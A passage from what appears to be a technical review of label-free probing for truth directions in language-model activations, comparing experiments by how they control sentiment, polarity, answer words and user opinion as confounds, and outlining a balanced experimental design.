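How prominent truth is depends on the texts as well as the model. The clear separation in Marks and Tegmark's plots came from datasets they had chosen so that little else varied. When they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped sentences by that word, such as those ending in "China". In Azizian and colleagues' mixed data, activations grouped mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

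A researcher can control a confound by keeping it out of the data or by varying it independently of truth. The first approach shows that a method can find truth when the rival is absent. Only the second shows that truth is more prominent than the rival. The closest label-free experiments combine the two approaches in different ways:

| Experiment | Sentiment | Affirmation | Polarity | Agreement | Did it find truth? |
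|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, CCS on facts paired with their negations | neutral | no answer word | cancels within pairs | no opinion | yes, in the larger models |
| Schouten and Bloem, four versions of each city claim | neutral | no answer word | varied | no opinion | yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues, film reviews with Alice's opinion | tied to the correct answer | normalised | not varied | varied | no |
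| Sadiekh and colleagues, safe and harmful statements | tied to the correct answer | normalised | varied in some data | no opinion | unclear |
| Lampinen and colleagues, CCS after a long conversation | not controlled | balanced | not controlled | the conversation takes a position | usually not |

In the first two rows, label-free search succeeded in finding truth on short, neutral facts with no answer word and no opinion, where none of the four features can stand in for truth. But polarity was the only competing feature present. When an opinion was present, the methods usually found it instead of the correct answer, and cluster normalisation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The probe that did best in the 2026 stress test handled several competing features at once, but it was trained with labels.

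No published experiment seems to have varied all four features independently of truth and then searched for directions without labels. One could do this by asking a model "Is this statement correct?" about statements that are pleasant or unpleasant and affirmative or negated, after a user has said that the statement is correct or incorrect. Asking about a quoted statement avoids the ambiguity of answering "yes" to a negative question.

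Suppose the correct answer (s), the attached answer word (w), the sentiment (v), the polarity (p) and the user's opinion (o) are each coded as +1 or −1, and all 32 combinations are balanced. Truth is then the product sw, agreement is ow, and a match in tone is vw. The activations can be written as a sum of terms, each a vector multiplied by a product of these variables. The two members of each pair differ only in w, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the 16 terms that contain w. Normalisation removes the term for w alone, leaving 15. If the vectors in these terms are at right angles to each other, the top principal component will be the truth direction only if the truth vector is the longest.
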